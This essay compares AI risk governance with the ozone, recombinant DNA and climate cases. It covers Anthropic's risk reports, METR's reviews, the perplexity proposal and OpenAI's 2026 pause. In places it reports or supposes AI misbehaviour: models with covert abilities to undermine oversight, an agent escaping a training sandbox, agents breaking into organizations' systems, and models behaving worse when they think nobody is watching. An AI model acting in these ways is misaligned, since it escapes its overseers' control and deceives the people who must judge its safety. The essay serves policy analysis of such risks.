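In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) reported a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe. In 2026 Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low", explaining that the incidents had made it less certain.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the reasoning in eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving signs the company would notice. Much of the rest depends on this claim, because the report treats the fact that no severe misalignment has been observed as evidence that there is none.

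The more reliable a search for misalignment is, the more a clean result should lower suspicion. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is severely misaligned, and a search then finds nothing. If the search would catch 95 percent of such models, that estimate should fall to about 0.6 percent. If it would catch only half, the estimate should fall only to about 5 percent. AISI's December results suggest that this kind of search is becoming less reliable, though they concern newer models than those in the August report.

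METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

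A rating that rests on limited capability will not last if capability keeps growing. The review covered models as of July, and Anthropic has released more capable ones since. It was also a fairly light review, based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but METR says the company made no redactions and that none of the conclusions changed.

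METR had much more access for a second review, which examined how much AI speeds up AI research. Faster research would leave less time to find and fix problems. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic defines this threshold as a doubling of the rate of progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as 3 times.

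Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, which is better than relying on Anthropic's alone but much weaker than evidence other scientists can examine.

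### How far researchers agree

AI researchers agree on more than the public debate suggests. Few now dispute that models sometimes act against their instructions. AISI and the companies both accept that nobody can yet guarantee that they won't, and AISI says that "alignment is not solved". Researchers disagree about whether these failures will lead to a loss of control or remain accidents that engineers can fix. The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, recorded that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe.

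No established procedure exists for narrowing that range. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes between gathering evidence, summarizing it, and working out what the field as a whole accepts. The International AI Safety Report, whose first edition had 96 expert authors, summarizes evidence well but was not set up to determine consensus. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, to do that, borrowing from the IPCC's methods. IPCC authors try to reach agreement through repeated discussion, and where they can't, they describe the disagreement in standard terms for likelihood. The United Nations has since created a scientific panel on AI modeled on the IPCC. Public letters cannot establish what the field accepts, because they list only people who agree.

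The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Planned Obsolescence describes a METR experiment that randomly assigned programmers to work with or without AI tools. The tools of early 2025 made them slightly slower. When METR tried to study the tools of late 2025, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they did not want to do their normal tasks without AI. The author doubts that the evidence on AI risk will ever be as solid as that on greenhouse gases, but thinks researchers could agree on enough to support serious technical standards in time.

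## How far the three cases apply to AI

### What the public statements claim

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the best-known warning about AI, a single sentence stating that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the technology, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critical history of such appeals, quotes the sentence in full.

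The statement gave no probability, timescale or mechanism. People who put the risk at 1 percent and people who put it at 90 percent could both sign, because the loss would be so large that either figure would make the risk a priority. Leaving these details out helped people who disagree about much else to sign the same text, but their signatures show only that they think the risk is not negligible.

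Two months earlier, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had asked more specifically for a six-month pause in training any model more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about a week before. The letter said such systems "can pose profound risks to society and humanity". More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused training.

In October 2025 the institute published a stricter call, which Hinton and Bengio also signed. The signatories want to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably.

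In the three historical cases, scientists had to persuade others that a danger was real. Under the 2025 call, developers would have to persuade scientists that their product was safe, much as manufacturers were expected to under Sweden's 1973 chemicals law. That may be a reasonable standard for something that could kill everyone, but it would be very hard to meet, because proof of safety is rare even for ordinary chemicals and no organization has the job of announcing that AI researchers agree.

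The table sets the three statements, and a figure that Hinton has given, against the five things a scientist can be confident about.

| | March 2023 letter | May 2023 statement | October 2025 call | Hinton's 10–20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mechanism is real | Models that developers cannot predict | No claim | Loss of control, among others | Included in the total |
| How large the effect will be | "Profound" | Extinction | Up to extinction | Extinction |
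| The effect has begun | No claim | No claim | No claim | No claim |
| It will do serious harm | It can | A risk, with no number | It might | 10 to 20 percent |
| Action is justified now | Yes, pause for six months | Yes, but no measure named | Yes, prohibit superintelligence | No claim |

Unlike Hansen on global warming, none of these people claimed that the harm had begun. Their wording is closer to that of the biologists' 1974 letter, whose signatories also asked for action against a possible harm without estimating its probability.

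### Personal percentages

Individual estimates of the danger from AI vary widely. In December 2024 Hinton told BBC radio that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in September 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which may cover much more than extinction. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has put the danger below 0.01 percent, less than a thousandth of Hinton's lower figure.

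Hinton has also said that his own estimate is above 50 percent, but that he quotes a lower one because other experts are less worried. His public figure therefore partly reflects their opinions, and averaging it with their estimates counts those opinions twice.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, think such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, and some critics say they carry no information at all. These critics are right that a single event cannot show whether an estimate of 15 percent was correct, but the estimate is still evidence of what the person giving it believes. Someone who says 15 percent thinks disaster is unlikely but not remote, and should accept large sacrifices to avoid it.

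A bigger weakness is that researchers with quite different beliefs can give the same number. Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 20 percent chance that anyone will build superintelligence in the next thirty years, and a 50 percent chance that it would then kill everyone. Another is certain that someone will build it but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would kill everyone. Both would put the overall risk at 10 percent. If a company then announced a working system, the first researcher should raise that estimate to 50 percent, while the second should keep it at 10 percent.

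Hansen's 99 percent was also open to misreading, but he had shown the calculation behind it, so his critics could argue about the standard deviation. Joe Carlsmith's estimate for AI allows that kind of argument, unlike a bare percentage, because it has six separate premises.

### Ozone had a yardstick

Chemists argued for a decade about how much ozone CFCs would destroy, but they agreed on what they were measuring. They could measure ozone from the ground, and manufacturers could count the tonnes of CFCs they made. Governments could therefore write the Montreal Protocol as a limit on production.

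In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a comparable number for AI. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that companies should adopt perplexity as a common measure. Jakub Pachocki is the company's chief scientist. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss is the average of this quantity over text that it has not seen:

−log(probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next)

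Perplexity is exp(loss). A model that typically gives the right continuation a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, which falls to 4 if the probability rises to 1 in 4. Pachocki thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from this process and that developers' other methods mainly harness it.

Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a policy that would use the measure. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed, or what would happen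 to a company that did not.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, which are summarised in a Japanese news article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward good answers. Companies can shift the number by changing how they train the model or format the test. A cap on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be a more dangerous way to make models capable.

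Kaplan's examples, as oaoage gives them, compare loss with an index of general capability on which a higher score is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

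A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan presumably chose the examples to make his point, but OpenAI's full curve supports it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. Loss then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubted this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

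Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because each measures it with its own code. Kaplan thinks only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable. He would rather combine several measures, including a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. General capability already has at least one public scale, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation group METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

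Kaplan has the better argument about whether loss alone can set a limit, but the history of ozone gives some support to Pachocki. Governments agreed to limit CFCs while estimates of the eventual ozone depletion still varied by a factor of two, because they could count CFC production. The treaty also had a gap like the one Kaplan describes, since manufacturers could have switched to chlorine compounds that it did not list. Governments added carbon tetrachloride and another solvent to the list in 1990.

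The larger difference is that chemists could roughly estimate how much ozone a tonne of CFC-11 would destroy, whereas nobody can say how much more dangerous a model becomes when its loss falls by 0.01. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's scale.

The amount of computing used in training, an older measure, has the same weakness. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Bommasani records that some researchers support such thresholds, some reject them as a poor guide to risk, and others would use them only alongside other measures. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is much better than computing power alone, because a good part of recent progress comes from using computers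 more efficiently.

### Who can stop the experiments

The biologists of 1974 could halt the work that worried them because it was their own, but most signers of the 2023 pause letter could only ask others to stop. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is a closer parallel to the DNA moratorium, though it differed in nearly every detail.

| | DNA moratorium | OpenAI's pause |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | July 1974 to February 1975 | 20 September to 1 October 2026 |
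| Who stopped | Every laboratory, as far as anyone knows | One company |
| What they stopped | Two types of experiment | Training and testing of the most capable models |
| Reason | A harm that nobody had seen | An agent had escaped from a training sandbox |
| Who decided to resume | About 150 scientists, with journalists watching | The company |

Blue and Hogan wrote in 2024 that the industry's need for profit made the chance of a moratorium "slim to none". That is still true of a moratorium across the whole industry. But a company later stopped its most important work for eleven days, and Constantin reports that the company said this came "at a real competitive cost".

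The pause reduced the danger from OpenAI's own systems, which was worth doing just after one of them had escaped, but it could do little about the danger from AI in general. If other companies carried on, the pause delayed the first dangerous system by at most eleven days, and only if OpenAI would otherwise have built it first. Altman and Brockman use the same reasoning to argue for shared rules, so that cautious companies are not left behind.

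Biologists had rivals too, and some had important experiments waiting. But they all stopped together, and the signatories had kept the list of experiments short partly so that others would accept it. The National Institutes of Health was then able to enforce the rules because it funded most of the research. No single funder has that power over AI companies. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that agreement was also easier because the field was small and under less commercial pressure.

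Grace found that companies followed the DNA guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, although nothing obliged them to. Many people in the 1970s had expected companies to be a problem, but the companies had money to spend on safety and strong incentives to comply. This is mildly encouraging for AI. However, the DNA rules mostly governed how companies did their experiments, while a pause would stop an AI company from making its next product.

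A pause also needs a definition of what has to stop. A biologist could usually tell whether the 1974 letter covered a planned experiment. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to write a similar definition for AI, to limit the computing power companies use to make models more capable. They wanted a definition that would actually slow progress, that companies could not evade by relabelling their work, and that experts could apply without much disagreement.

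Westover and Sheffield rejected the simplest solution, counting everything an AI company does, because they want companies to spend the remaining computing power on safety and outsiders to keep their access to the models. But any exemption leaves room for dispute about what it covers. They would rather restrict some harmless work than exempt work that speeds up AI, and they admit that no definition can match the real effect of every activity.

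### What could play the part of natural variability?

Hansen's critics proposed a specific alternative explanation, natural variability. Testing it took several more years and better models, but scientists knew what they had to find out.

For AI, the closest thing to natural variability is ordinary accident, such as testers leaving a network connection open, or a model misunderstanding its limits and continuing in order to finish a task. The worrying explanation is that some models have lasting aims their developers did not intend. Both could produce the incidents of 2026, but the two explanations predict different things.

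| If the incidents are accidents | If models have lasting unintended aims |
|---|---|
| Clear instructions and better security should end nearly all of them | Some should continue whatever the instructions |
| A model should stop once it has finished its task | It should go on seeking access or resources |
| Behaviour should be much the same whether or not anyone is watching | Behaviour should be worse when the model thinks nobody is watching |

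The evidence so far mostly fits the first column, since just telling a model the limits of its sandbox greatly reduced escapes in Anthropic's tests. But a model that was hiding its aims would also follow clear instructions during a test, so the third row matters most.

AI researchers have a great advantage over Hansen, who had only one planet to observe. They can run the same situation thousands of times, changing only one factor. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3 percent of runs when it classifies the situation as a likely test and in 6 percent when it does not. With about 750 runs of each kind, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95 percent confidence level. They can also train two small models that differ only in the suspected cause of the bad behaviour, but they would then have to show that the result holds for large models.

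AI researchers also have problems that Hansen did not. A model may recognise a test and behave differently, and researchers cannot be sure which runs this affects. They also lack a long baseline, because companies replace their models every few months and keep improving their methods of finding incidents, whereas Hansen could compare the 1980s with thirty years of temperatures from the same planet. A rise in reported incidents could come from worse behaviour, more agents or better searching, much as a rise in measured temperatures could have come from cities growing around the thermometers.

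Grace also described how scientists can judge their efforts to prevent a catastrophe by measuring something that makes it more likely. They may never see an ocean current collapse, but if they are confident that carbon dioxide raises the risk, they can measure carbon dioxide instead. In 2015 she found no strong example of such an indirect measure for either recombinant DNA or AI. A model's loss and the rate of sandbox escapes are now candidates, but nobody has shown how closely either is related to the chance of catastrophe.

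### Interests, speed, reversibility and substitutes

The cases also differ in ways that affect how far to trust a warning and how costly it is to act on one.

| | Ozone | Recombinant DNA | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who warned | University chemists | Biologists who did the experiments | A government scientist | Academics and heads of AI companies |
| Speed | CFC production doubled in about eight years | A new method made the experiments easy within a year or two | About 0.2°C per decade | New leading models every few months |
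| Can people undo the harm? | Yes, over decades | Not if a dangerous organism spread widely | Only very slowly | Not if they lose control for good |
| Substitutes | Other propellants, then other refrigerants | Weakened bacteria | Other sources of energy | Weaker or narrower models |

Molina and Rowland sold nothing that competed with CFCs, and the biologists gave up some of their own work. The heads of AI companies, however, warn about a product they are racing to build. Their warnings may advertise how powerful the product is, or encourage rules that only established companies can afford. On the other hand, OpenAI gave competitors useful information by publishing its loss figures, as Pachocki acknowledged. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, which makes a commercial motive less likely in his case.

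People can also be too relaxed about their own work. Berg, Watson and Singer noticed that biologists tended to think their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Grace reports that Robert Pollack, who had first objected to Berg's plan, described a "shade" that comes over one's eyes, and said he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake. This is a good reason to let outsiders judge whether a company's models are safe, even when its leaders are sincerely worried about AI.

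AI is also moving faster than the other three subjects did. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index rose 90 percent faster in the two years to late 2025 than in the two years before. METR's measure, which tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, also showed a speed-up, but a smaller one of 40 percent.

AI researchers would find it hard to reach agreement the way climate scientists did. The IPCC has produced six full assessments in 37 years, or about one every six years. On that schedule, an assessment that started when GPT-4 came out in 2023 would be ready in 2029.

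The harm from delay is also harder to judge for AI. Scientists could estimate from the lifetime of CFCs that three more years of emissions would add about half a percentage point to the ozone loss. AI has no such formula. If catastrophe requires abilities that models do not yet have, a year's delay might do no harm, or a model might acquire those abilities during that year.

On reversibility, AI is more like recombinant DNA than ozone. A company can switch off a model on its own computers, but nobody could remove CFCs already in the air. Once the company has published the model's files, though, it cannot recall them, just as a laboratory could not recall an escaped microbe. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* takes its title from Altman's remark that control, too, cannot be recovered once lost.

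The threat of lawsuits is also a weaker pressure when the harm is irreversible. At Asilomar, lawyers' talk of negligence suits frightened the scientists into agreeing on rules, but Sundaram (2023) points out in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that even the richest insurer could not pay out after human extinction. Lawsuits and insurance may still make companies more careful about smaller accidents, some of which could lead to larger ones.

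The biggest practical difference may be that safer substitutes are harder to find for AI. American companies could replace the CFCs in most spray cans with another gas or a pump, chemists could look for a refrigerant without chlorine, and weakened bacteria let biologists do most of what they had planned. But if Pachocki is right that a model's intelligence comes mainly from one training process, the ability that makes it useful for research is largely the same ability that would make it hard to control.

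Companies could still stop at weaker models, or build ones that are very good at a single task. Such models would probably be enough for most of what people use AI for today. People would give up any advances in medicine and science that superintelligence would have brought, and those are about as uncertain as the harm it might cause.

### Lessons that others have drawn

Grace chose Asilomar because it might show whether efforts to make AI safe were unrealistically ambitious. She compared the two on six points and found them fairly similar on four. In both cases the risk was new and hard to reason about, the remedies were mostly useful only if the danger was real, and people could not safely learn from their mistakes. MIRI, the research institute that published her study, cautioned that nobody had independently checked the study's conclusions.

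She thought AI differed on the other two points, but her remarks on both are now out of date. In 2015 she wrote that AI researchers were "rarely the people leading action on AI risk", whereas many respected biologists had led the action on DNA. Hinton and Bengio have since become two of the most prominent people warning about AI. She also wrote that most work on AI risk was preparation for dangers at least fifteen years away, while the biologists were dealing with experiments already planned. David Baltimore told her that the biologists had spent little time on anything more than five years off. AI agents have now broken into real organizations' systems, so at least some of the danger is immediate.

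Asilomar is therefore a closer match for AI than it was when she wrote, except that AI research has become far more commercial. Her question about remedies is still useful. Better laboratory habits turned out to be valuable even though the feared bacteria did not exist. Secure test environments would likewise be worth having even if no model ever develops aims of its own.

Blue and Hogan draw nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that Asilomar let a small group of experts define the problem, settle it among themselves and present the result to everyone else. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held its own conference at Asilomar, which produced 23 principles for AI. Blue and Hogan object that the invited experts gave the public no say in the agenda and focused on distant catastrophes instead of harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and surveillance.

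Some of the original organizers came to share part of this view. At a third Asilomar meeting in 2000, many of them joined ethicists, lawyers and officials to ask whether the Asilomar approach still worked. The participants concluded that it no longer did, because opinion on biotechnology had become polarized and scientists had too much money at stake. In 2008 Berg advised publicly funded scientists to find common cause with the public early. He warned that once company scientists dominate a field, it will "simply be too late". By that standard it is already too late for AI, since companies build all the leading models.

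Blue and Hogan's objection about who decides is strong whether or not superintelligence is a real danger, because people who might all die have at least as good a claim to be heard as people who might lose their jobs. Blue and Hogan also endorse critics who said in 2023 that phrases such as "human-competitive intelligence" oversold what the systems could do, but that claim is much harder to defend in 2026.

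The three cases do not show that wider participation would lead to different decisions. The residents' panel in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reached a position on recombinant DNA close to the scientists' own, although its approval had a legitimacy that theirs lacked. The 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence partly answers Blue and Hogan, because it would make public support a separate condition for lifting the ban.

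Sundaram thinks people invoke Asilomar so often because they have a narrow idea of how scientists can govern themselves. She includes less dramatic methods, such as open letters, organizing by technology workers, and a rule introduced in 2020 by the AI conference NeurIPS that required authors to describe how their research might affect society. Such practices shape what researchers choose to work on before anyone needs a moratorium, but they are slow and do not constrain a company that keeps its research secret.

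Bommasani, who wants NeurIPS to follow the IPCC's example, suggests starting with trials that need few resources: a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of attendees. The IPCC's approval process, which he also describes, would be hard to copy. Governments review its summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science. This process gives governments a reason to accept the result, and NeurIPS has no such arrangement with them.

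He also reports the criticism that a group that has to agree tends to focus on expected outcomes it can quantify, and may omit or play down extreme ones. This matters more for AI than for climate, because the warnings about AI concern extreme outcomes, which are also where experts disagree most. Surveys could help if NeurIPS published the full range of answers alongside any text its members agreed on.

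Bommasani would start with narrower technical questions, such as which tests of a model are trustworthy and what kind of threshold should bring a model under a rule. An agreed answer to the threshold question would have helped OpenAI and Anthropic in their exchange over perplexity. But the AI industry provides much of NeurIPS's funding and many of its attendees, so the conference would need strict conflict-of-interest rules before outsiders had much reason to trust its answer.
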